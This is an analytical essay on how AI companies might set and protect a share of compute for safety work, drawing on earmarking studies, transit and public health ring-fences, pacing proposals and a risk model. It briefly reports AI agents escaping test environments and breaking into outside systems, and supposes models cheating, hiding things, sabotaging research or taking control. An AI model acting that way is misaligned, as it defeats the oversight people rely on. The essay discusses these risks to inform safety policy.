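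The wording of the commitment determines which teams lose compute in a shortage. If a fault at a data centre leaves a company with 70 of its usual 100 units of compute, a safety team with a 10 percent share falls from 10 units to 7, the same proportional cut as every other team. A safety team guaranteed 10 units keeps all 10, and the other teams absorb the whole loss. Either arrangement is defensible, as long as the company chooses it before the fault occurs.

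The definition of a shortage matters more than the choice between these. If it includes times when teams want more compute than the company has, the exception could apply permanently, because chips are so scarce. The definition is useful only if it means having fewer working chips than planned and excludes a product launch that needs more.

### A percentage, a number of chip-hours or a sum of money

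A company can also promise safety work a fixed number of chip-hours or a fixed sum of money. Safety's share of total compute falls under both promises, but at different rates. Suppose total compute triples every year while the price of compute falls by 30 percent a year. In the first year, the company has 100 units of compute, and either promise gives safety 10 of them.

| Promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
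|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of the total | 10 units (10%) | 30 (10%) | 90 (10%) | 270 (10%) |
| A fixed sum of money | 10 units (10%) | 14 (4.8%) | 20 (2.3%) | 29 (1.1%) |
| Fixed chip-hours on first-year chips | 10 units (10%) | 10 (3.3%) | 10 (1.1%) | 10 (0.4%) |

A fixed number of chip-hours is worth more if the team has a right to use the newest chips. If the price of compute falls only because chips get faster, those hours are worth as much as the fixed sum.

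Prices may also rise, and after an increase like the 30 percent one in early 2026, a fixed sum buys 23 percent fewer chip-hours. If the team spends the money inside the company, the company sets the price of compute and can raise it. Money does let the team buy compute elsewhere when the company's chips are busy, though the company may not want its unreleased models running on someone else's machines.

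The percentage in the first row may be generous or merely adequate, depending on whether safety experiments must grow with the models. Gan points out that in a scenario where total compute doubles every six months, the compute in a constant 5 percent share doubles too. If safety researchers need a certain number of experiments regardless of model size, they will soon have more compute than they need. But Gan's model assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. On that assumption, the table's promises of fixed amounts would be nearly worthless by the fourth year.

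A percentage is the weakest of the three when a company shrinks. If the company lost half its compute, the safety team would lose half of its compute too, even though the company's existing models would be as risky as before. A company could guard against this too by promising a percentage or last year's amount, whichever is greater.

### When a floor changes nothing

A company that would have spent 6 percent of its compute on safety anyway can meet a 5 percent floor without changing anything, and still gain goodwill by announcing the floor.

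The floor still helps in that case, because it limits later cuts. Suppose the company would otherwise drop to 2 percent in one quarter out of ten, when a launch runs short of chips. The floor then adds 3 percentage points in that quarter, or 0.3 points on average across the ten. The benefit is modest, and it isn't visible in the other nine quarters, when the company does what it would have done anyway.

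A floor above the current level can also add less than it appears to. Suppose the central safety team gets 2 percent of compute, and product teams use another 4 percent to test and repair their own models. The company announces a protected 5 percent for the central team, then cuts the product teams' safety work to 2 percent on the grounds that safety now has its own budget. The protected amount has risen by 3 points, but total safety compute has risen by only 1, from 6 percent to 7. This displacement cancels two-thirds of the increase.

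The total may even fall if the company treats the minimum as a maximum. In the company that already spent 6 percent, a manager who wants chips can now argue that safety has its guaranteed 5 percent, and the company can reassign the sixth percentage point without breaking its commitment. The safety team also has a harder time defending requests for more, since the company has in effect published a figure for how much is enough. There is less evidence about this than about displacement, which economists have studied for decades in government budgets.

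### What happens to money with a label

Earmarking, the practice of reserving a tax for a particular service, has a respectable defence in economics. *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (Buchanan, 1963) compares a voter who faces a single tax for a fixed bundle of services with one who can decide on a separate tax for each. The second voter can get closer to the mix he wants. This supports letting people decide separately how much of each service to buy, but gives no reason to expect them to buy more. The argument also assumes that the earmarked tax is the service's only source of money. If a government tops up the service from general funds, it can reduce the top-up by whatever the earmark brings in.

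Research on grants to US states suggests, however, that money often stays in the budget that receives it. A state that receives an unconditional federal grant could pass most of it on to residents as lower taxes. Hines and Thaler (1995) explain in *The Flypaper Effect* that standard theory predicts a grant will raise state spending only as much as an equal rise in local incomes would, which is about 5 to 10 percent of the grant in most states. Many studies have found much larger increases, some close to the whole grant, which economists call the flypaper effect because the money sticks where it hits.

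Politicians had long expected this. In the 1830s Congress paid off the federal debt and decided to share its surplus among the states. Hines and Thaler quote Senator Henry Clay's prediction that the states would use the money to build "every desirable object of improvement". They also review studies that found similar behaviour in firms, so their evidence is more relevant to AI companies than if it came only from governments.

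But the estimates vary widely, mostly between 30 cents and a dollar of extra spending for each dollar of grant, and some of the effect may come from how economists measured it. Some grants match what a state spends itself, which makes each extra dollar of spending cheaper for the state. If researchers mistake these for lump sums, they will overestimate how much lump sums raise spending. States that want more of something may also lobby harder for grants to pay for it. The economist Brian Knight allowed for such lobbying in a 2002 study of federal highway grants and found that states cut their own road spending by about as much as they received. Later estimates for highway grants have been higher, so his result probably doesn't apply everywhere.

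The largest difference between a grant and an AI company's compute floor is that a grant brings in new money from outside, while a floor only earmarks chips the company already has. The flypaper evidence therefore fits better where a government or donor pays for a safety team's compute. Inside a company, a protected budget may last out of habit, or because renegotiating it every quarter is too much trouble. I expect this to protect a safety budget in ordinary quarters but to fail when a launch is short of chips, which is when protection matters most.

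### Rules against displacement

US grant programmes often include rules to stop recipients from withdrawing their own money. A "maintenance of effort" rule requires a recipient to keep its own spending near its previous level. Under Title I, the main federal programme for schools with many poor pupils, a district must generally spend at least 90 percent of what it spent the previous year.

An AI company could adopt the same rule but would have to apply it to safety's share of compute, not the amount. Otherwise, a company whose total compute triples could keep safety compute at 90 percent of last year's amount and still cut safety's share by 70 percent. The rule also gives managers a reason to avoid generous years, since each one raises the standard for the next, and to make cuts just before the rule takes effect. Basing the standard on an average over several years would weaken these incentives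 but not eliminate them.

"Supplement, not supplant" rules forbid recipients from using a grant in place of money they would have spent themselves. Nobody can observe what a recipient would have spent, so auditors have to rely on an indirect test. They used to check whether a school district was using federal money for something it had paid for with its own money the year before. Since 2015, Title I has instead required districts to show that they distribute their own funds among schools without considering which ones get federal money.

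The newer test would suit a compute budget because it examines a procedure, so nobody has to guess what would have happened otherwise. A company could let its safety team apply for ordinary research compute on top of the floor, and forbid managers from citing the floor as a reason to refuse. Managers might still refuse for that reason and record a different one, but a long run of refusals would be visible in the records.

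### The 0.75 percent rule for US transit

The 2021 infrastructure law requires some public transport agencies to spend a minimum share of their federal funding on safety. According to the Federal Transit Administration's *Bipartisan Infrastructure Law changes to 49 U.S.C § 5329(d)* (2022), agencies that receive the main federal grant for urban transit and serve an area of at least 200,000 people must put at least 0.75 percent of that grant into safety-related projects. For a $100 million grant, that is $750,000. The minimum is based on the federal grant alone, so it doesn't grow when an agency collects more in fares or local taxes.

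The floor applies every year, regardless of the agency's safety record. If the agency misses one of its safety targets, the percentage stays the same, but the next year's set-aside must go to projects reasonably likely to help the agency meet the target, such as changes to vehicles or training staff to calm confrontations. Under the 2024 regulation, reproduced in the Federal Transit Administration's *49 CFR part 673 Changes (April 2024)* (2024), the agency must also assess the risk behind the missed target and take steps to reduce it.

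A committee with equal numbers of managers and frontline workers' representatives sets the targets. Each target must be lower than the agency's average for the past three years, but the Federal Transit Administration's *Safety Performance Targets Guide* (2024) lets the committee choose how much lower. An agency with 90, 110 and 100 injuries in those years could adopt a target of 99.

Even with easy targets, a large agency will probably miss at least one. The guide lists eight measures, including collisions, injuries and assaults on staff, and requires separate targets for rail, fixed-route buses and other bus services. An agency that runs all three has 24 targets. If it had an independent 10 percent chance of missing each one, it would miss at least one target in 92 percent of years. The true figure is lower because a bad year for collisions is usually a bad year for injuries too. Still,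 the restriction may well apply to big agencies in most years.

Linking the use of protected money to a measured failure is a good idea, and AI companies could copy it. For example, if a company's monitoring missed too many of a model's attempts to cheat, part of the next quarter's safety compute would have to go to better monitoring. The 0.75 percent rule is less useful for raising total safety spending, because it doesn't require an agency to maintain safety spending from its own funds. An agency that already spends more than 0.75 percent of its grant on eligible projects can comply by labelling them.

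Checks on the rule are also fairly light. In its explanation of the regulation, the Federal Transit Administration (2024) described annual certifications by the agencies, reviews every three years, and investigations of specific complaints. Respondents including unions and members of Congress had asked for stronger enforcement, and three of the responses estimated that about 50 agencies were not complying with the law. The regulator did forbid the executive who runs an agency from breaking ties on its safety committee, because that would have given management the final say on the targets.

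The floor also depends on the grant, since 0.75 percent of a smaller grant would be a smaller amount. The Congressional Research Service's *Surface Transportation Reauthorization* (2025) noted that Congress had authorised the transit programme only until September 30, 2026.

### England's public health grant

England's ring-fenced grant for public health was much larger, but councils could interpret its purpose loosely. In April 2013 the government moved responsibility for services such as sexual health clinics and drug treatment from the National Health Service (NHS) to 152 local authorities. It gave them a ring-fenced £2.7 billion for the first year. Their other funding was shrinking at the same time. The National Audit Office's *Public Health England's grant to local authorities* (2014) put the fall in government funding at 28 percent in real terms over the spending period that began in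 2010.

Within a year, councils were using the grant to fill the gaps. *Raiding the public health budget* (Iacobucci, 2014), an investigation for the medical journal BMJ, drew on freedom-of-information replies from 143 of the authorities. Many had used public health money to support services such as housing, parks, leisure centres and trading standards. One director of public health said he knew of no authority that wasn't using the budget to support other services.

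Sheffield gave the clearest account of how it did this. It cut most of its grant-funded contracts by 11 percent, which freed about £3 million. It spent the money on breastfeeding support, domestic abuse services and similar work that it had previously paid for from its own budget. The council said these services would otherwise have been vulnerable to cuts. Gabriel Scally, a former regional director of public health, told Iacobucci that Sheffield was simply substituting public health money for its own.

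Both descriptions are accurate. The council had about £3 million less of its own money for this work, and the ring-fence couldn't replace it. By using the grant, Sheffield chose which services would lose money. Its director of public health argued that this could be the right choice if the services it rescued did more for health than the ones it cut. But anyone who looked only at the grant would have seen public health funding going up.

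Duncan Selbie, who ran the national agency responsible for the grant, defended the councils. He argued that their duty was to improve people's health, not to preserve particular services, and that prosperity, jobs and decent neighbourhoods did more for health than anything else. He may well have been right about health, but if the grant could pay for anything that improves it, the grant could pay for almost everything a council does. An AI company stretches its promise in the same way if it counts "safety-adjacent" projects as safety work.

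The rules allowed most of this. The National Audit Office confirmed that councils could use the grant for services they had once funded in other ways, as long as they met their public health duties, and warned that total spending on public health might fall as a result. Such a fall would have been hard to detect in the first figures, because 81 authorities initially reported spending nothing on at least one of the six services they had to provide.

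Some of the current terms are tighter. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Public health ring-fenced grant financial year 2026 to 2027* sets out a grant of £4.404 billion, which includes two smaller ring-fences: £1.1 billion for drug and alcohol services and £152.8 million for helping people stop smoking. The department calls each council's share of these a minimum, which may discourage councils from treating it as a ceiling. It also tells them not to use the smoking money to replace programmes in NHS hospital wards and maternity services. Each council's chief financial officer and director of public health must certify how the council spent the grant.

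For the remaining 70 percent or so, the department still looks at the "primary purpose" of the spending. Councils may also pool the grant with other money and spend it on other functions if they believe those functions significantly affect public health. The government seems to have responded to the grant's vague purpose by adding narrower ones within it, which protects the named services but leaves the others as exposed as before.

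The ring-fence also did not protect the size of the grant. The LGA, which represents councils and campaigns for more funding, says the government has cut the grant by £858 million since 2015. That figure is hard to interpret because governments have also paid for some public health work through separate, temporary grants. The King's Fund, a health think tank, warns that the main grant has become a less reliable guide to what councils spend.

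### When a team cannot use its share

Fixed shares can also waste compute. A safety team that is new, or has just lost several researchers, may be unable to use its full share while other teams wait for chips. If it has 5 percent of the company's compute and uses 70 percent of that, 1.5 percent of the total sits idle. At Anthropic's level of spending in the second quarter of 2026, the idle compute would cost $84 million a quarter. The team might also run pointless experiments to avoid losing its allocation.

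In Gan's simulations, a company that commits early to a constant share does almost as well as one that chooses its share once it knows how safety research will develop, except when safety work also makes models more capable. This is some reassurance that a company can choose a sensible share in advance. But Gan's model includes compute and not the people available to use it, so it doesn't address the objection about idle chips.

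Letting other teams run jobs on the safety team's idle chips would avoid most of that waste, provided those jobs stop as soon as the safety team wants the chips back. This reverses the arrangement in the earlier example, where the safety team's jobs had to stop. The borrowing teams would lose some work to interruptions, but they would be using hours that would otherwise go unused.

Carry-over removes the incentive to run pointless experiments, provided the company doesn't punish the team for using it. Under the English grant, councils can keep unspent money in a ring-fenced reserve, where all the original conditions still apply. But under the 2026 to 2027 terms, the department may reduce the grants of councils with large or repeated underspends, which gives them a reason to spend before they are ready. An AI company would do better to ask first why the hours went unused, since the cause may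 be its own hiring freeze.

A new team can also start with a smaller share that rises on fixed dates. For the company whose compute triples each year from 100 units, safety's share could rise from 2 percent to 4, 7 and then 10. The team would get 347 units over four years, compared with 400 if it had 10 percent from the start. It loses only 13 percent because most of the compute arrives in the last year, when its share has reached 10 percent. Proportionally, the loss is largest in the first year, when the team gets a fifth of what it would have had. Gan's argument for early safety work is therefore a reason not to make the ramp slower than hiring requires. The promise also has to include the dates, because otherwise the company can describe any shortfall as the early part of a ramp.

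Finally, the company can let only the safety team release hours the team doesn't need. The team would agree to each transfer in advance and could ask for a percentage of compute in return later. Its consent is a weaker safeguard if the person asking for the chips also decides the team leader's pay or next budget. A written record of each release would show whether the team gives up its hours in quiet months or mostly in the weeks before a launch.

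## How large the share should be, and what gives way to it

Anthropic puts about 6 percent of its research compute into safety. Outside proposals set the share several times higher, and the most recent ones would also reduce research that makes models more capable.

### The proposed percentages

The best-known figure is one-third, from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), in which Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least that share of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. They argued that only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, that training bigger models won't solve the open problems, and that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. These are reasons to spend much more,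 but not reasons to choose a third over a quarter or a half. The paper describes a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but the two would be equal only if capabilities also received a third and the remaining third went to neither.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, made the same request twice. The first statement, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), asked leading developers for at least one-third and asked governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, repeated the figure. Neither statement gives a calculation. Six people who signed the first statement also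 co-wrote the *Science* paper, so the three documents are weaker support for the number than statements from three separate groups would be.

All three refer to budgets, which cover salaries as well as chips, and the *Science* paper's list of work includes reducing bias and defending against misuse. If compute were divided in the same proportions as the budget, a company that used 45 percent of its compute to serve customers and 55 percent for research of all kinds would have to give safety about 18 percent of the total. Anthropic would have to increase safety's share of its research compute more than fivefold.

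The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, proposed shares of compute instead. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in August that the US government require AI companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety work that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research and everything else. They offered both numbers as examples, to adjust as governments measure how capable models have become, and called their proposals tentative after "the better part of a week" of work.

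In November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* to cap the compute used for capability research and let other uses grow, rather than reserve a share for safety. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI builds its own successors. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use it to prepare stronger rules.

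Their worked example, which uses a slightly looser limit, shows where the compute might go. Capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of the total, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Research that doesn't advance capability and the automated filters that watch for misuse each rise only from 4 to 11 percent. About seven-tenths of the freed compute goes to customers. A cap on capability research guarantees compute for safety research only if it comes with a minimum share for that research.

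A fourth approach raises the minimum share as models improve. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, proposes requiring 25 percent of compute for safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of model ability, and more after that. The percentage is based on nuclear plants, which often spend 20 to 30 percent of their capital costs on safety.

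The score of 205 seems to come from an analogy too. The post puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and that from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the worst AI attack so far, at $3 billion to $6 billion. It assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. The best public model at the time of the hack scored 169, and Chernobyl was about seven doublings worse than the hack, which gives roughly 205. ptd admits the doubling rule is heavily simplified. Another weakness of the nuclear comparison is that a reactor's builder pays for containment walls and backup pumps that engineers already know how to make, whereas much AI safety research is a search for methods that don't exist yet.

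| Proposal | Floor for safety | Limit on capability research | Ground for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' calls, 2023 and 2024 | A third of the research budget | Two-thirds of the research budget | Neglect of safety and the size of the risks |
| August 2026 minimums | 25% of compute | 5% of compute, after both minimums | None; given as examples |
| November 2026 cap | None | 15% of compute | An estimated delay of one year |
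| Rising floor | 25% of compute at a score of 205 | None | Safety spending at nuclear plants |

### Pacing

The AI Futures Project's proposals are forms of pacing, deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable AI without stopping development. In July 2026, by the count of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would need. They were worried about companies handing AI research over to AI models. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026).

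The size of a safety team's share was mostly a matter for the team and its managers until pacing made it a regulatory question. Taking compute from capability research slows a company down wherever the compute goes, and a company that slows down alone may be overtaken, so how much compute it is willing to move depends on its rivals. Anthropic acknowledges this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it publishes figures on its compute and expects them to shift if companies coordinate. A regulator, however, can hold all the companies in its country to the same limit.

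Supporters disagree about when a limit should apply. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) distinguishes an unconditional cap, such as 10 percent throughout the period of fast progress, from one that applies only when a risk assessment or capability test calls for it. IFP prefers a conditional cap. It would identify the most dangerous forms of automated research, set a threshold for each, and encourage companies that cross one to move compute and staff to customers, new applications or safety. It leaves open whether the government should influence where the resources go, since slower progress could delay new medicines and economic growth. A conditional rule imposes little burden if the danger never appears, but it works only if someone notices in time that a company has crossed the threshold.

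Limits on compute for research can also slow the discovery of better methods. Lifland argues that if a regulator only delays large training runs, researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime. A company could then apply them all at once when training resumes, or a rival could steal them.

### How Gan's model works

None of the proposals calculates how much danger a given share would remove. Gan's model is an attempt to do so for a single company under a regulator that wants to minimize the chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The model covers the 18 months the company needs, at full speed, to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, the company gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, while its total compute doubles every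 six months.

The first part of the model gives the pace of capability research:

pace = research productivity × (research share × total compute)^ε

The exponent ε measures how much the pace depends on compute. Gan sets it at one half, so halving the research share multiplies the pace by √0.5, or about 0.71. With the same exponent, Larsen and Dean's example company would work at 48 percent of its former pace if it cut its research share from 64 percent to the proposed cap of 15 percent.

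A company working at 71 percent of full speed takes 22.1 months to make 18 months of progress. This is less than the 25.5 months that simple division gives, because the slower company reaches the later stages when it has more compute. With compute doubling every six months and an exponent of one half, research capacity doubles every twelve months. The total research done by month t is then proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, which is 1.83 at month 18. At 0.71 of the normal pace, the company reaches the same total when 2^(t/12) − 1 equals 1.83 ÷ 0.71, or 2.59, which happens at month 22.1.

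The second part describes how quickly the company learns to make its models safer:

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

When a company learns at full speed, half of the learning comes from watching the models it has released and needs no dedicated compute. The other half comes from dedicated compute, with diminishing returns. What the company learns reduces all later danger, and at the starting share it halves that danger about every eight months. The table applies the formula to larger shares.

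| Safety's share of all compute | Learning speed | Months of work to halve later danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 18% | 1.45 | 5.6 |
| 25% | 1.62 | 5.0 |
| 33% | 1.79 | 4.5 |

Five times the compute makes learning only 1.6 times as fast, but the effect accumulates because each halving applies to all future danger.

The third part calculates the danger in each month:

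danger = (risk of having a model this capable + risk of each step up × pace) × e^(−knowledge)

Slowing down adds to the first kind of risk because the company spends more months with each dangerous model. The second kind depends on the number of steps the company takes, not its speed. Slowing down also gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each step. In the main scenario, the total chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent.

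In the model, the value customers get from the service rises with the square root of their compute, so cutting their share from 45 to 35.2 percent reduces that value by 11.5 percent. Gan sets this loss, equivalent to about two months of service, as the most the regulator will accept in the main scenario. No level of capability may arrive more than a year late.

### Early safety work

If customers give up this much at a constant rate, safety's share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. The same sacrifice reduces the risk more when safety gets most of its extra compute early. In the best such plan that Gan found, safety's share starts at more than a third of all compute and falls in steps to 5 percent by the middle of the capability scale, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent instead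 of 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. Capability research keeps its 50 percent of compute throughout, so no capability arrives late.

Besides reducing more of the later danger, early safety work costs customers less, because they give up compute while models are weak.

This conflicts with a floor that rises with capability. ptd would match safety compute to the danger of current models, whereas Gan would spend heavily before the danger comes. The disagreement depends mostly on whether work on weaker models helps with stronger ones. In the main scenario, safety knowledge never goes out of date and safety research is equally productive at every stage. For safety compute to grow relative to customers' compute, safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the 18 months, and even that might not be enough. Researchers who doubt that work on today's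 models will help much with later ones have a reason to prefer the rising floor.

Even the best early plan leaves a lot of danger. A 51 percent chance over 18 months averages about 4 percent a month, and a 14 percent chance averages 0.8 percent. Lifland and colleagues' August proposals also described a direct limit on risk, with 1 percent a month as an example. A company could therefore follow Gan's plan and still run about four times that risk in the more dangerous scenario.

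### Whether customers or capability research should pay

In the constant-share plan, moving a unit of compute to safety from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than moving one from customers. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that the company will free when it no longer needs capability research.

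How much customers lose from a delay depends on how much of that freed compute they could use. If they could use all of it, their share would jump to 95 percent at the end of the period, and any delay would lose them a lot of compute. The compute for extra safety work should then come from the customers' share. If they could never use more than 45 percent, a delay would deprive them only of the better models, and taking the compute from capability research would do less harm. The two options are equally good if customers could use at most 63.5 percent.

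If a company spends more than 64 percent of its compute on capability research, a small cut slows progress so little that extra safety compute should come from that research, however much compute customers could use later. Anthropic spent at least 73 percent of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on things other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from capability research. But not all of that was capability research, and the minimum for 2025 was 62 percent, below the threshold. A regulator that applied the rule to these accounts might have told Anthropic to take compute from customers in one year and from research in the next.

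As the sacrifice grows, more of it should also come from capability research, because each further cut hurts customers more than the last. The table shows the chance of catastrophe in the 75 percent scenario under the best time-varying plans Gan found.

| Limit on what customers lose | Only customers pay | Research may pay too; customers can use all freed compute | Research may pay too; customers can use none of it |
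|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% of service value | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Slowing research adds almost nothing at the smallest sacrifice. At the largest, slowing research cuts the remaining risk by about a third in one case and by half in the other, and delays progress by roughly three to five months.

### When a constant share is good enough

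Gan bases the case for committing early to a constant share on tests under 13 assumptions about how safety research will work. In the ten where safety work doesn't also make models more capable, a share committed to early came within 0.3 percentage points of the best constant share a regulator could have picked with full knowledge. The regulator can work out beforehand what each share will cost customers and how much delay it will cause, because neither depends on how productive safety research is. Among the shares whose cost and delay are acceptable, the best choice is also much the same in all ten.

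This no longer holds when safety work also speeds up capability. A given share then causes less delay and costs customers less, so a regulator who knew this could require more safety work. Under the 11.5 percent limit, not knowing it could add as much as 5.9 percentage points of risk. The comparison covers only constant shares. In the main scenario, the best constant share still leaves 6.7 percentage points more risk than the early plan when customers pay.

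Overlap between safety and capability work also affects a cap on capability research. Larsen and Dean count any compute that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Projects that do both would have to compete with ordinary capability research for the 15 percent, so companies might drop some of the safety work they find most useful.

### The assumptions behind the risk figures

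The percentages above are outputs of a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, as does the judgment that stricter safety rules would lower the risk to 40 percent. Gan interprets that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. The model's figure for the productivity of safety research is the value that makes the pause lower the risk to 40 percent. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well, and it can't independently support the AI Futures Project's proposals.

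Whether the compute should come from capability research or from customers depends on other assumptions. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive, taking compute from capability research would remove less danger than taking it from customers. How quickly the value of serving customers levels off as they get more compute matters even more. If it levels off faster than a square root, the compute should come from capability research in almost every case, and if it levels off more slowly, it should come from customers. Price evidence suggests that it levels off faster, because demand for AI output rises only slightly more than in proportion when prices fall. But that evidence covers short periods, and customers may later find more uses for cheaper AI.

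The main scenario also assumes that the danger ends once the company has AI better than the top experts, perhaps because such AI could help control its successors. In one variant where the danger continues, the choice of what to cut to make room for safety work hardly changes, but the constant-share plan leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

### People, ideas and automated research

More chips help only if researchers have worthwhile experiments to run on them. Bengio and colleagues warn that some safety problems may need "leaps of progress", and they don't know whether technical work can solve them in time. A safety team with five times the compute and the same people might mostly run larger versions of experiments it already understands. The learning formula accounts for this only partly, through diminishing returns to compute.

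Some safety work can already use a lot of compute without many more people. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the figure OpenAI gave in August for its new monitoring. At 20% overhead, monitoring takes a sixth of the combined total. But monitoring runs a safeguard rather than developing better ones, so a company could devote a large share of its compute to it and learn little about controlling stronger models. A single minimum covering both monitoring and research may therefore leave research short.

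Automated safety research addresses the shortage of people more directly. If AI models can think of experiments, run them and interpret the results, a company can turn compute into research labour. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned its work around this possibility in 2023, and there is now some evidence for it. In one project that IFP describes, Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97 percent. Two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in a similar time, five to seven days.

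That is a large difference, but it comes from two people working on one problem where progress was measurable. IFP notes that models' gains on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to messier ones. Much safety research is messy because it is hard to tell whether a model is hiding something. Automated researchers could also add to the danger. Lifland and colleagues suggest limiting which models companies may use for AI research, partly because a strong enough model could sabotage the work or shape its successor to suit itself.

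Compute would have diminishing returns even with good automated researchers. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that 3.5 times the compute makes AI research about 1.9 times as fast, which fits the exponent of one half in Gan's model. If all safety learning came from compute at that rate, raising safety's share from 5 to 25 percent would make learning 2.2 times as fast instead of 1.6 times.

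Automation also makes the division of compute more important. While people do the research, a safety team that is short of chips still has its staff. Once models do most of the research, safety's share of a company's research labour will be close to its share of the research compute. At Anthropic's 2026 allocation, safety would have about 6 percent of the labour.

### The cost of moving alone

A careful company that shifts compute to safety may fall behind a less careful one, and the world could end up with more dangerous AI than if the careful company had not slowed down. Gan's model accounts for this only through the one-year limit on delay. It doesn't include a rival that could catch up sooner or slow down in response.

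In the model, a company that moved ten percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety, cutting capability research from 50 to 40 percent, would finish about five and a half weeks late. It could avoid the delay by taking the compute from customers instead, but it would then lose revenue to its rivals and might afford fewer chips later. The model leaves out this effect because the company's total compute grows at the same rate whatever it earns.

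Unsafe work can cause delays too. Parrack reports that OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, after its AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems. A company that avoided such setbacks might lose no time overall, but it is hard to know how many of these setbacks extra safety compute would have prevented.

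Parrack's main argument is that the US, which has about nine times as much AI compute as China, could slow its research and still match China's pace with a fraction of its chips. This gives some reassurance to a US government that wants to hold all its companies to one limit, but a single company can't rely on it. OpenAI, for example, had less than twice as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates.

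Companies could also coordinate without a law. Larsen and Dean think that audited reports of how each company divides its compute would let rivals trust one another's promises to slow down. But this protects careful companies only if the others join, and a company that believes it can win has the least reason to join.

### Choosing a number without good evidence

Neither the proposed shares nor the current ones are based on measurements of how much danger they would remove, and nothing suggests that Anthropic calculated its 6 percent from the size of the risk. The lack of evidence is therefore no reason to prefer today's level to a higher one.

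The choice depends largely on which mistake would be worse. Too large a share wastes chips and delays useful products, but a company can correct it within a few months. Too small a share could contribute to an irreversible disaster. This favours erring on the high side, as Bengio and colleagues argue, though it sets no upper limit. The diminishing returns in Gan's formula weaken the case for very large shares. Going from 5 to 10 percent speeds learning by 0.21, while going from 25 to 33 percent adds 0.17 and takes more compute.

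Better numbers would require measuring how much particular safety work reduces danger, which Gan lists among the things needed to test the model. A company could start by raising safety's share in steps and recording what each step achieved. For example, one group of staff could build test models with hidden flaws, and the company could count how many more of the flaws the safety team found with twice the compute.

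## Counting safety compute and checking the count

A company that promises a share of its compute to safety work has to be able to measure that share. The best public measurement is Anthropic's estimate that safety research received about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026. This figure depends heavily on what the company chose to count. Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and plans to have outside evaluators check them.

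### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic labelled that week's research workloads as best it could and left out two kinds of work that another company might include: projects that make models both safer and more capable, and the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the automated filters that look for misuse. For these reasons it considers 6 percent a conservative estimate, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

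The same article reports that safety's share of the compute for research led by AI models was about 12 percent. Together, the two figures imply that AI-led work used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute, because 12 percent of any larger portion would exceed safety's 6 percent share of the total. If AI-led work used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining research compute was only 4 percent. Anthropic's safety researchers may rely on AI agents more than their colleagues do, or a few huge training runs led by people may account for most of the remaining compute.

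Neither figure is a share of Anthropic's total compute. If research and development used 60 percent of that total that week, safety research got 3.6 percent of it.

Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute doesn't directly measure the company's effort on safety. This is a fair point, since a dozen people who read a model's reasoning for signs of deception may use few chips. But that doesn't mean 6 percent is enough, and OpenAI's former safety team said it was short of chips. A company could answer part of the question by publishing safety's share of research staff next to its share of compute. If a team has 15 percent of the researchers and 6 percent of the chips, its work might need little compute, or it might be waiting for chips. The team's record of refused compute requests would show which of these is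 true.

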